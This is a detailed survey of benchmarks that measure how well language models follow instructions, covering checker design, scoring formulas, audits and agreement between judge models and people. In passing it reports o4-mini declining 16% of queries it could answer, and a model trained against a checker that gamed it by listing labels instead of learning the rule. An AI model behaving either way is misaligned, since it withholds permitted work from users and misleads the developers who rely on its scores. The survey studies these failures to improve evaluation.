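A company that builds an application usually writes a long set of instructions that apply to every request. AgentIF (2025) is a benchmark of such instructions for agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as search or databases. According to *SEIF* (2026), AgentIF contains 707 instructions from 50 real applications. They average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, more than three times as many constraints as a request in WildIFEval. The constraints include tool-use rules, conditional rules, formatting requirements and safety requirements. A program checks some of them, a judge model checks others, and the rest need both.

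Developers of models also have their own categories. In April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, it published the six categories of its internal test of instruction following:

- **Format:** produce the answer in a specified format.
- **Negative instructions:** avoid a specified behaviour.
- **Ordered instructions:** carry out steps in a given order.
- **Content requirements:** include certain information.
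- **Ranking:** sort the output in a specified way.
- **Overconfidence:** admit when the requested information is not available.

This scheme separates prohibitions from required content, while WildIFEval combines them. The scheme has no separate category for length or tone. Its overconfidence category has no direct counterpart in WildIFEval, but it matters to a company whose chatbot might otherwise invent an answer about a product.

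Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, tested instructions of this kind at Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service chatbots. They selected 600 queries from the company's internal benchmark and paired each with extracts from a knowledge base. The model had to answer from the extracts while following the instructions for one of five roles, such as IT support agent or teachers' support agent. The IT agent had to acknowledge the problem with empathy, answer the question and ask a follow-up question, using at most four sentences and 100 words.

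Claude Sonnet 4 acted as the judge and listed the rules that each answer had broken. The researchers defined four categories of violation:

- **Content scope:** the answer goes outside the chatbot's subject.
- **Format:** the answer breaks a rule on structure, length or layout.
- **Tone and style:** the answer does not match the prescribed voice.
- **Procedure:** the answer departs from a required pattern, such as the steps for passing a customer on to a specialist.

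They tested 12 models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. The table shows nine of the 13 results. The third column gives the average number of violations per query across the 600 queries, and the last gives the share of queries that the model answered correctly.

| Model | Violations | Per query | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Medium) | 660 | 1.10 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 1.22 | 86% |
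| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 1.30 | 87% |
| o4-mini | 812 | 1.35 | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,061 | 1.77 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,077 | 1.80 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 1,094 | 1.82 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 1,202 | 2.00 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 2.22 | 76% |

Even the best model broke more than one rule per query on average. The study does not report how many rules applied, so these counts cannot be read as failure rates. The judge had to identify the explicit and implied rules itself, and one that divided the instructions more finely would have counted more violations. Claude Sonnet 4 judged its own answers, which may have helped it rank third among the 13 models.

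The results again show that a model can follow constraints well and still do worse on the core task. GPT-4.1 mini broke far more rules than o4-mini but answered more queries correctly. On 16% of all queries, o4-mini declined to answer even though it had enough information.

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves compliance. Their best evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 9% fewer rules with reasoning than without. Comparisons between models are less consistent. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, broke many more rules than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which answered without reasoning.

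The IT agent's instructions required the reply "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to any question outside its subject, but another prompt, which the researchers used with all five roles, prescribed a differently worded apology for the same situation. A model could not give both replies exactly as written, so some of the counted violations may have been unavoidable.

The researchers define four categories of violation but report only a total for each model, so a developer cannot tell which kinds of rule a model broke.

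### Limits of observation

A count of violations cannot show whether an IT agent wrote 130 words instead of 100 because it failed to attend to the limit or because it tends to write long answers. Tripathi and colleagues suggest that long prompts draw attention away from the instructions, but they did not vary prompt length and acknowledge that they could not isolate a mechanism.

Larger samples do not remove this problem, because real requests differ in many ways at once. In WildIFEval, models met about the same share of individual constraints however many a request contained. Extra constraints may not overload a model, or people who set many constraints may choose easier ones, which could hide the overload. The low scores on length are also hard to interpret, because many length constraints required an exact number, while a constraint on emphasis leaves more room for an acceptable answer.

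To separate such explanations, a researcher has to change one feature of a request and keep the rest the same. Canaverde and colleagues partly did this by putting real constraints into simulated conversations. A language model wrote 50 questions that each of 200 invented people might ask during a day. The researchers made seven versions of each sequence of questions, differing only in the constraints and when they appeared, which gave 1,400 conversations. A turn counted as correct only if the answer met every constraint in force.

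The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between the first turn and the fiftieth for five of the seven versions. The average covers 11 models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which performed best overall.

| Constraints in the conversation | Average fall | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26 | 11 |
| Three, given at the start | 38 | 24 |
| One, replaced every 10 turns | 23 | 12 |
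| One at the start, with another after 10 and 20 turns | 65 | 40 |
| Random additions and replacements | 27 | 9 |

The largest drop is partly due to the design, because those conversations began with one constraint and ended with three. But after the third constraint was added, average accuracy was also lower than in conversations that had three from the start. Models therefore had more trouble with constraints added during a conversation than with the same number given together.

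Two features of the method affect these figures. First, in a test, the judge, GPT-oss-120B, rejected 11.5% of answers written to satisfy a constraint. Some of those may have been real failures, since the researchers checked only a subset by hand. A steady error of this kind would lower accuracy throughout a conversation but would not by itself cause a decline. Second, some conversations became too long for a model to process in full, so the program dropped the oldest part, which could include the only statement of the constraint. GPT-oss-120B produced the longest conversations and may have lost accuracy this way. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell by 54.5 points with a single constraint, although its conversations were on average less than a third as long as GPT-oss-120B's.

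In conversations where a new constraint replaced the old one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level after each replacement, even after 40 turns, so a long conversation did not prevent models from following a constraint they had just received. Accuracy then often declined faster than it had after the first turn, so the earlier conversation still had some effect. The model may lose track of an instruction as the conversation continues, or it may copy its own earlier answers once one of them has broken the constraint. Either would produce the same decline and allow accuracy to recover when the constraint changed.

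## Tests that a program can check

A program always gives the same answer the same result, and anyone can read the rule in its code to find out why. In Canaverde and colleagues' experiment, the researchers could not look up the rule the judge model had applied when it rejected an answer written to satisfy a constraint.

### What makes a constraint verifiable

A constraint is verifiable if a deterministic program can compute

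f(y, p) = 1 if the answer meets the constraint, and 0 if it does not

from the answer *y* and the constraint's parameters *p*. For "at least 400 words", IFEval stores two parameters, the relation "at least" and the number 400. The checker counts the words and returns 1 if there are 400 or more. It does not read the prompt, so it is only right if the stored parameters match what the prompt asks for.

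"Write in a funny tone" is not a verifiable constraint because readers disagree about what is funny, so there is no agreed answer for a program to compute. A program could still return a consistent 0 or 1, for example by counting exclamation marks, but a verifiable constraint also needs a standard that people share closely enough to write down as a rule. Zhou and colleagues leave out instructions like this one because the standard behind them is unclear.

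Even counting words or sentences requires deciding what counts as one. "The well-known Dr. Smith paid $3.50." has six words if a program splits text at spaces, but eight if it treats every unbroken run of letters or digits as a word. It has three sentences if every full stop ends a sentence, but two if the full stop must also come before a space or the end of the text. These differences hardly matter when a 450-word answer has to reach 400 words, but they can determine whether an answer passes when the constraint sets an exact number.

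Designers can settle such cases in the prompt or in the checker. One IFEval instruction type requires the model to separate paragraphs with three asterisks, and another requires two line breaks. *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) requests a sentence of exactly 82 characters and specifies that spaces count. *LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) defines the units in the checker. A paragraph is a block of text set off by at least two newline characters, and a bullet point can start with an asterisk, a hyphen or a number such as "1.". This definition is public, though a user who asked for bullet points might not accept a numbered list.

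### How IFEval works

Each of IFEval's 25 instruction types is a template with blanks for values such as a number, a keyword or a language. The table gives one example from each of the nine groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | Answer entirely in a given language |
| Length | 4 | Write at least, around or at most a set number of words |
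| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript that starts with a given marker |
| Detectable format | 6 | Put a title in double angular brackets |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request, then answer it |
| Letter case | 3 | Use only lowercase letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by attaching constraints to basic requests. They used a language model to filter out illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, and then to reword the prompts, and they edited the results by hand. The rewording mattered because, if every word limit were phrased the same way, a high score might only show that a model handled that phrasing well.

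The resulting test has 541 prompts. The same type of instruction appears with different values, such as 450 to 500 words in one prompt and 350 to 400 in another. Rewording the prompts makes the test more varied, but even a small change can alter the instruction while the stored parameters stay the same.

### Strict and loose scoring

Strict scoring applies the checker to the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring applies it to eight versions of the answer and gives a pass if any version passes:

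f_loose(y, p) = max f(Tₜ(y), p), for t = 1, …, 8

Each T is a way of editing the answer. The three basic edits are removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, removing the first line, and removing the last line. The line edits are meant to discard openings such as "Sure, here it is:" and closings such as "Hope it helps." The eight versions are the unchanged answer, the three single edits, the three pairs of edits, and all three together.

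Zhou and colleagues give an example in which strict scoring is wrong. A prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". The model ends it with those words but puts "I do like the cake" in bold, which adds two asterisks on each side. A reader sees the required ending, but a program comparing the characters returns 0 because of the asterisks. Loose scoring removes the asterisks, finds a match and returns 1.

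Loose scoring can also pass an answer that breaks a constraint. Suppose the summary of customer complaints must be under 100 words and a model writes 112. The first line, which gives the main finding, has 15 words, and the last line has nine. Removing asterisks doesn't change the word count, so the eight versions have only four different lengths: 112, 103, 97 and 88 words. The answer passes because the two shortest lengths are under the limit, although those versions omit the main finding.

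| Version | Words | Under 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 112 | No |
| Without the first line | 97 | Yes |
| Without the last line | 103 | No |
| Without either line | 88 | Yes |

The summary passes because the program discarded its main finding. An answer can pass in the same way if a forbidden word appears only in its first line. But removing lines cannot help an answer reach a minimum length, so loose scoring is more likely to produce false passes for upper limits and prohibitions.

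The formula also treats each constraint separately, so loose scoring can count two constraints as met when no single version of the response meets both. For example, if the discarded first line contains the only use of "refund", the summary may meet the keyword constraint only with that line and the length constraint only without it. Zhou and colleagues recommend loose scoring only as a complement to strict scoring.

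A large gap between the two scores suggests that a model often writes the required text but adds formatting or a greeting. A developer would still have to read the answers to rule out false passes like the 112-word summary.

### Scores since 2023

Under strict scoring in 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 76.9% of prompts and 83.6% of constraints. Loose scoring raised these figures to 79.3% and 85.4%. Google's smaller PaLM 2 S gained slightly more, from 43.1% to 47.0% of prompts. Formatting and greetings therefore explain only a small part of either model's failures.

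Scores are now much higher. Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-5 in 2025. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which collects figures from developers' model documentation, lists a strict prompt-level rate of 96.5% for Sarvam-105B-1711 in November 2026, averaged over four runs. It also lists 96.7% for LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and 92.4% for K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion. A small model can now outscore one more than 400 times its size, so the benchmark is no longer a useful guide to which model is more capable overall.

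Small differences between published scores may also come from how the scores are calculated. Liquid AI scored its earlier LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct by averaging the strict and loose versions of both the prompt-level and constraint-level rates, according to the model's page on Ollama. GPT-4's 2023 answers would score 81.3% by that method, more than four points above their strict prompt-level rate.

The best models now score so close to the maximum on IFEval that harder tests have become more useful for comparing models. According to Ai2, which developed IFBench, the testing organisation Artificial Analysis has added the benchmark to its overall index. Building more complex constraints from simple parts is another way to make tests harder.

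### Generating constraints from a grammar

IFEval's designers wrote each type by hand. Yao and colleagues instead defined a formal grammar, a set of rules for building constraints from a few parts. COLLIE has two basic kinds of constraint:

- **Count:** the number of times something occurs. For example, count(T, word, "happy") ≤ 3 means that the text T contains "happy" at most three times.
- **Position:** what appears at a particular place. For example, pos(T, word, 3) = "happy" means that the third word is "happy". Negative numbers count back from the end, so −1 is the last word.

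The units are characters, words, sentences, paragraphs and whole passages. A position can sit inside another position. The expression pos(pos(T, paragraph, 3), sentence, −1) picks out the last sentence of the third paragraph. "And" and "or" join constraints together. Three of the requirements on the summary of complaints fit in one line:

count(T, word, passage) < 100 ∧ count(T, word, "refund") > 0 ∧ count(T, word, "failure") = 0

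COLLIE has no unit for bullet points, so it cannot represent the bulleted list. It cannot represent the reassuring tone either, although Yao and colleagues point out that researchers could add sentiment constraints if they also supplied a way to check them.

Random values can produce requests that nobody could fulfil. No grammatical English sentence has two words and begins with "The", for instance. A sentence of 1,928 words is possible but hardly natural. COLLIE avoids both problems by taking its values from existing text:

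1. A researcher writes a constraint structure and leaves the values blank, such as "a sentence with *x* words".
2. A program searches Wikipedia, news articles and books from Project Gutenberg for text that fits the structure, and takes the values from it.
3. Another program turns the completed constraint into an instruction in plain English.
4. A parser checks the model's answer against the original formal expression.

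Yao and colleagues used 13 structures to create 2,080 test items, which call for text ranging from a single word to two paragraphs. Every instruction has at least one solution in natural language. One item requires a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth.

GPT-4 satisfied 50.9% of the constraints on average in 2023, the highest rate among five models. It always succeeded when it had to begin a sentence with a given word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when it had to end with one. A plausible explanation is that a model writes from left to right, so it can place the first word immediately but has to plan towards the last. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the tasks that fix a last word also require the model to produce a set number of words, sentences or paragraphs.

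### Locating part of an answer

LexInstructEval, by Ren and colleagues, uses a similar grammar but adds lines, bullet points and punctuation marks to the units. Each constraint has three parts: a procedure that sets where to look and whether to count, a relation that sets how to compare, and a value to compare with. The table applies this scheme to four invented constraints.

| Constraint | Procedure | Relation | Value |
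|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | Count the words | Less than | 100 |
| Include bullet points | Count the bullet points | More than | 0 |
| Mention "refund" in the last sentence of the third paragraph | Third paragraph, then last sentence | Contains | "refund" |
| Start every paragraph with "Customers" | All paragraphs | Starts with | "Customers" |

For the constraint on the third paragraph, the checker extracts that paragraph from the answer, then extracts its last sentence and searches it for "refund". A constraint that applies to all paragraphs fails if any paragraph breaks it.

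Further rules prevent meaningless combinations. "More than" can follow only a count, so no constraint can require the text of a sentence to be greater than five. Other rules remove roundabout constraints. Requiring everything before the fifth sentence to start with a certain word is the same as requiring the first sentence to start with it, so the grammar allows only the simpler form. Templates turn the constraints into ordinary language, a language model filters out awkward or contradictory prompts, and human experts review the rest.

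The benchmark has 1,243 English and 1,232 Chinese instructions, which the researchers wrote separately rather than translating. OpenAI's o3 had the highest strict score of the 31 models tested in 2025, at 70.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.9%. Loose scoring raised Gemini's result by 8.2 points, the largest gain of any model. Ren and colleagues describe models with large gains as "sloppy but smart", although some of the extra passes could be false positives.

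In tests of o3 and DeepSeek-R1, adding a level to the procedure, such as moving from a paragraph to a sentence within it, usually reduced accuracy more than adding another simple constraint. Locating the right part of the answer therefore seems to be a separate difficulty. The checker's score cannot show whether this caused a particular failure, because the score is 0 whether the model put "refund" in the wrong sentence or left it out.

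### Audits of checkers

A deterministic checker can be consistently wrong. Dong and colleagues found faulty test cases in IFEval through manual review and user reports. They sorted the faults into four classes and listed 49 affected prompts, about 9% of the benchmark.

| Fault | Example | Prompts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Checker does not match the prompt | The prompt asks for at least five sections, but the checker accepts only exactly five | 37 |
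| Stored values contradict the prompt | The prompt asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but the stored relation is "less than" | 5 |
| Typing error in the prompt | The prompt asks for exactly six asterisks, then shows seven | 1 |
| Incompatible constraints | The model must repeat a request that contains commas and use no commas | 6 |

Most of these faults would affect few answers. Of the 37 mismatched prompts, 29 asked for all capitals or all lowercase letters, and the checker also required English, which the prompts did not mention. A model that answered an English prompt in English would meet that requirement anyway. The contradictory values and incompatible constraints, which affect 11 prompts or 2% of the set, are more serious because they can make the checker reject every answer that obeys the prompt.

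The researchers usually repaired a test by changing the prompt to match the checker. For example, they reworded the prompt about the letter "o" to require fewer than six. GPT-5's score of 95.9% comes from the corrected version, so these faults do not explain its remaining failures. They may still affect scores on the original version.

Dong and colleagues also automated part of the review by giving GPT-5-mini each prompt together with the checker's code and asking it to find mismatches. During development, it flagged 898 of 900 test cases in which they had planted errors. A person who reads only the prompt would miss many such faults. The prompt about the letter "o", for example, looks reasonable until one sees the stored relation.

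Another kind of audit compares a checker's results with human judgements of the same answers. Anand and Chattaraj (2026) did this in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* for a benchmark that puts up to 20 constraints in a prompt. They wrote 24 constraints but set aside two, which asked for an analogy and a counterargument, because checking them needed a judge model. For 19 of the other 22, they assigned about 500 labels by hand without seeing the checkers' results. Eighteen of the 19 checkers matched the human labels exactly.

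The exception was the checker for at least two named sources, which matched the labels on 12 of 15 answers and wrongly failed the other three. This constraint is one of the hardest in the audit to reduce to a pattern of characters, since a source can be a person, a report or an organisation.

The audit also found a bug in the checker for a constraint that limited the title to ten words. The checker treated the first line of each answer as the title. Some answers began with a line of symbols marking the start of computer code, and the checker accepted that line as a short title. Anand and Chattaraj fixed the checker and re-marked the saved answers. The repaired checker is one of the 18 exact matches.

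An earlier pilot had changed more results. After it, the researchers stopped counting superficial differences as errors, such as the type of list marker or the capitalisation of a heading, which reversed 8.0% of the checkers' results. Changing only what the checkers accepted had a larger effect than many of the differences between leading models on IFEval.

The researchers labelled only 15 to 31 answers for each checker in the final audit, so a checker that matched every label could still make errors. A checker that was wrong on one answer in ten would match all of 15 labels about 21% of the time. LexInstructEval's audit was similar in size, with 500 samples across the benchmark, and its checker matched human experts' judgments on 97% of them. Disagreement on 3% of samples matters little when two models score 70% and 51%, but it could reverse the order of two models that score 95.9% and 96.5%.

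Evidence from other fields suggests which errors to expect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers used to train language models, mostly on mathematics and programming. When rule-based checkers accepted a mathematical answer, it was correct at least 99% of the time, but on average they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. Many of the rejected answers were in an unexpected format, like the postscript in bold. Tests of computer programs more often made the opposite mistake and accepted faulty code, because they tried too few cases. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends mainly on what it tests and who wrote it.

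### The objection about surface form

An accurate checker may still measure something unimportant. Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge that their checkers "capture the letter, not the intent" of an instruction. The summary containing only the word "refund" is an extreme case.

A pass can also be weak evidence that the instruction had any effect. Zhou and colleagues print an IFEval prompt that asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. The model gave the name, place and year in 11 words. It would almost certainly have stayed under the limit without the instruction, so the pass is little evidence that it can control length. A developer could find such cases by running the prompt without the constraint and checking how often the answer passes anyway.

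The problem gets worse when developers train models to pass the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which models had to work out a logical rule, but the checker tested only the labels they assigned to the examples. After training, one model listed the labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks instead of finding the rule. The checker applied its criterion correctly each time, but the criterion did not match what the designers wanted the model to learn.

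A judge model would not necessarily do better than a program on the same constraints. Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether judge models could choose the better of two answers when the instruction contained a lexical constraint. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their best method raised this to 55.6%. Judges have improved since then, but a program is still simpler and more reliable for checks such as whether a word appears in a text.

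Programs can also check far more answers than a person realistically could, which makes large experiments practical. In a pilot study of word limits, Dong and colleagues varied the number of words and the relation in 48 prompts, which produced 10,944 versions. Because the checkers give repeatable results, other researchers can correct an error and mark old answers again, as Anand and Chattaraj did with the titles.

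The objection is more serious for some constraints than for others. If a form accepts only 100 words, the word count itself matters to the user. Software that reads JSON needs a valid file, and a program can check validity better than a person can. The objection is stronger when a countable feature stands in for something else, such as a reading-ease score for clarity or the number of named sources for good evidence. An answer can then meet the constraint without giving the user what they wanted.

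Researchers can keep the exact check and measure quality separately. COLLIE's constraints come from human-written texts, so researchers can compare a model's answer with the original. *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025) reports two scores on COLLIE tasks, one for meeting the constraints and one for coherence. With both, a developer can distinguish a model that writes well but miscounts from one that meets the constraints by writing nonsense.

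## Tests that need a judge

Tone and most content constraints need a judge model. Many benchmarks give the judge a checklist of narrow questions, because a single overall rating would not show which requirement an answer missed.

### From a request to a checklist

For InFoBench, Qin and colleagues had experts write 2,250 yes-or-no questions about 500 instructions. Even a small departure from a requirement counts as a "no". If nine hotel reviews have one sentence each and the tenth has two, the answer gets a "no" on whether every review is one sentence long. The judge, GPT-4, received the questions about each answer one at a time, along with its verdicts on the earlier ones.

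The researchers call their score the decomposed requirements following ratio, or DRFR:

DRFR = Σ rᵢⱼ ÷ Σ mᵢ

Instruction *i* has mᵢ checklist items, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item *j* and 0 if it does not. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 met 90.1% of the 690 items in the easy half of the benchmark and 89.1% of the 1,560 items in the hard half, or about 622 and 1,390 items. Its score was therefore:

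(622 + 1,390) ÷ 2,250 = 0.894

DRFR is a constraint-level pass rate, but some of its items cover the core task, such as whether the text is a questionnaire at all.

Instructions with many items influence the ratio most. The hard half contains 248 of the 500 instructions but 69% of the items. Vicuna 13B, a small model that did much worse on the hard half, scored 78.4% but would have scored 80.6% if each half had counted in proportion to its number of instructions. In CFBench, Zhang and colleagues instead calculate the share of items met in each answer and average those shares, so every request counts equally.

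Qin and colleagues also tested whether checklists help people agree. Three experts assessed five models' answers to 50 instructions, first with an overall rating from 1 to 5 and then with the checklist. The researchers used each set of scores to decide which answer in a pair was better, or whether the two were equal. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts reached 0.28 with ratings and 0.53 with checklists. Part of the improvement may come from the order, because the experts had already read the answers when they used the checklist.

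GPT-4 reached 89% accuracy against the experts' majority verdicts, compared with 84% for crowd workers. It took an hour and cost about $19, while the experts needed 24 hours and cost about $1,416. The lower cost explains much of the appeal of judge models. But a judge cannot fix a vague item. One item in the easy half is whether a questionnaire is "helpful" to hotel guests, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people would struggle to agree on it.

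### Items that depend on others or matter more

DRFR counts every item separately and equally. Suppose a user writes: "List the three most common complaints in this report. Then suggest a remedy for each in one sentence. Keep the whole answer under 100 words and the tone reassuring." The model lists three complaints, but one, about packaging, is rare in the report. The table shows an invented checklist for this answer.

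| Item | Judge's verdict | With the dependency rule | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists three complaints | Yes | Yes | Secondary |
| They are the three most common | No | No | Primary |
| Suggests a remedy for each one listed | Yes | No | Primary |
| Each remedy is one sentence | Yes | No | Secondary |
| Under 100 words | Yes | Yes | Secondary |
| Reassuring tone | Yes | Yes | Secondary |

The answer meets five of six items, so its plain score is 83%.

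Wen and colleagues apply a dependency rule in ComplexBench. An item *q* counts as met only if the answer also meets every item *p* on which *q* depends:

r′(q) = r(q) × ∏ r(p)

In a chain of tasks, the items for each task depend on the items for the task before it. When the model has to choose between branches, the items for a branch depend on whether it chose correctly. In the example, the two items about remedies depend on the list of complaints, so they now fail and the score drops to 50%.

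The rule makes sense in that the user did not want a remedy for packaging, but it is harsh because the other two remedies may be good. A developer looking for weaknesses should also keep the original verdicts, since the model did limit each remedy to one sentence.

Wen and colleagues tested the rule on 500 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better answer or a tie. The rule slightly increased how often the automatic scores matched the human choice, from 57.4% to 61.4%, but the scores still often differed from it. When the judge instead gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 10, the ratings matched the human choice 51.2% of the time.

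CFBench instead takes account of priority. An answer that misses any primary requirement scores 0. If it meets all of them and *A* is the share of secondary requirements met, then:

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × A

The answer passes if this score is above 0.8, a threshold that Zhang and colleagues based on user feedback. The answer about complaints misses a primary requirement, so it fails. If the annotator had marked that requirement as secondary, the answer would have met four of five secondary requirements, scored 0.9 and passed. The result can therefore depend on one person's view of what matters most to the user.

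Under this formula, an answer that misses one of two secondary requirements scores 0.75, which is a fail. An answer can miss a requirement and still pass only if there are at least three secondary ones. The average CFBench request has about four requirements, roughly two of them primary, so many requests allow no misses. DeepSeek-R1, the best model in the comparison, met every requirement on 69.9% of prompts and passed 78.3% under the priority rule.

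Other benchmarks adjust the count differently. *TOWER* (2024) arranges InFoBench's questions in a tree and uses the tree to weight them. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, leaves out conditional items whose conditions were never met. For example, a rule that applies only when the agent deletes a file does not count toward the score if the agent deletes none.

### AdvancedIF

*StructFlowBench* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for concentrating on single requests, although people usually talk to chatbots over several turns. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, covers both single requests and conversations of several turns. It also tests whether models follow system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user writes anything.

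Experts wrote all 1,645 prompts and a checklist of up to 20 items for each. The same person wrote a prompt and its checklist, which reduces the risk that the items misstate what the prompt meant. Reviewers then checked the lists several times. A language model can write checklists more cheaply but less reliably. When He and colleagues trained one on thousands of expert checklists, the items it wrote for new prompts only partly matched the experts' items.

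The judge, o3-mini, decides whether an answer meets each item, and the answer passes only if it meets them all. In one example from the researchers' data for training judges, a user asked for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by duration, with each trail's name in bold, italics and underlined. The answer met six of the seven items, including the order and the format of the times, but it fails under this rule because the names were only in bold.

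The table gives the share of answers that passed in each setting. The models reasoned before answering.

| Setting | Prompts | Items per prompt | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single request | 402 | 7.44 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Instructions carried through a conversation | 736 | 6.08 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.81 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |
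| Average of the three settings | | | 77.9% | 74.7% | 63.8% |

Conversation prompts have the fewest items, so the number of items cannot explain their lower scores. If every item in a setting were equally likely to fail, independently of the rest, GPT-5's scores would mean it met about 98% of items in single requests, 95% in conversations and 97% with system prompts. By this rough estimate, items in conversations were the hardest to meet, although the system-prompt setting has the lowest overall score.

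All these scores probably understate how well the models handle ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only prompts on which a model had already failed to follow an instruction in its final answer.

These models date from 2025. In one of the more recent results on AdvancedIF, Goldstein and colleagues measured an average of 39.2% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 2026. For larger and newer models, the closest figures come from *ComplexIF*, which has 1,471 new tasks modelled on 517 AdvancedIF prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 76.5% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.9%, averaged over three judges. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the tasks and judges differ.

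### Agreement between judges and people

Goldstein and colleagues give the most detailed account of a judge's errors. For their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, they compared the verdicts of Gemma 4 31B with human labels on 305 items.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| People: met | 221 | 6 |
| People: not met | 45 | 33 |

The judge was right on 83% of the items, but a judge that always answered "met" would have been right on 74%. F1 is a better measure here because it combines precision, the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that are correct, with recall, the share of all such cases that it finds:

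F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For unmet items, the judge's precision was 85% (33 of 39) and its recall was 42% (33 of 78), giving an F1 of 0.56. For met items, F1 was 0.90, and the reported figure of 0.73 is the average of the two. The judge was usually right when it marked an item unmet, but it missed more than half of the unmet items that people found.

Other judges make the opposite error. Given the same items, Qwen2.5-32B rejected 96 of the 227 that people had accepted. People accepted 74% of all items, Gemma 87% and Qwen 52%, so the same answers could get very different scores depending on the judge.

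A judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads. In these tests, the judge saw only the section, table or list to which the constraint applied. When Goldstein and colleagues instead gave Gemma the full request and the whole document, its F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.54 and it accepted 292 of the 305 items. Even the much smaller Qwen3-8B, shown only the relevant text, did better than Gemma with the whole document. Many of the errors seem to come from failing to find the right passage in a long answer.

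On items that a program could check, ComplexBench's judge matched human judgments 82.0% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.4% when the judge only extracted the relevant part of the answer and a program checked it. On open-ended items, which the judge assessed without a program, agreement was 86.3%.

He and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.723 for o3-mini, the judge in AdvancedIF. Training on people's verdicts raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 0.515 to 0.728, about level with o3-mini. These values and the 0.73 for LIFT-Bench come from different sets of items, so their similarity does not mean that the judges are equally good.

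Purpura and colleagues report higher agreement for MOSAIC. Two experts labelled 250 answers, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, had agreement of 0.82 and 0.83 with them, compared with 0.94 between the experts. The gap suggests that the judge made errors a careful person would not. The paper does not name the agreement statistic, which makes the figures hard to interpret. If they are simple percentages, a judge that accepted nearly every answer could also score highly on constraints that most answers met.

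### Agreement between judges

Simple percentages are misleading in the same way when researchers compare two judges. Suppose each judge passes 900 of 1,000 items. If they chose the items at random, they would still agree on about 820, because both would pass 810 and both would fail 10. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, pₒ, exceeds the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

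If the judges agree on 950 items, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.72. But they agree less often about which items fail. If the 50 disagreements are split evenly, each judge fails 25 items that the other passes, so a quarter of the failures that one judge reports would pass if the developer switched to the other.

In *ComplexIF*, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B judged the same answers from 14 models. Each pair of judges agreed on 94% to 96% of all items, but a program had decided about a fifth of them, so the judges could not disagree on those. On the rest, each pair agreed 93% to 95% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 85% agreement, so kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64.

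The overall scores also depended on the judge. The table shows the share of tasks on which five of the models met every item.

| Model tested | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
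| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores the judges gave a model averaged 7.1 points across all 14 models and reached 8.7. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. But the judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. A judge that is strict with every model lowers all the scores without changing the order much, and random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of items.

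A judge might also favour its own answers. *ComplexIF* found no clear sign of this in GPT-OSS 120B. The model scored its own answers 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did on average, but the gap was even larger for two unrelated Qwen models.

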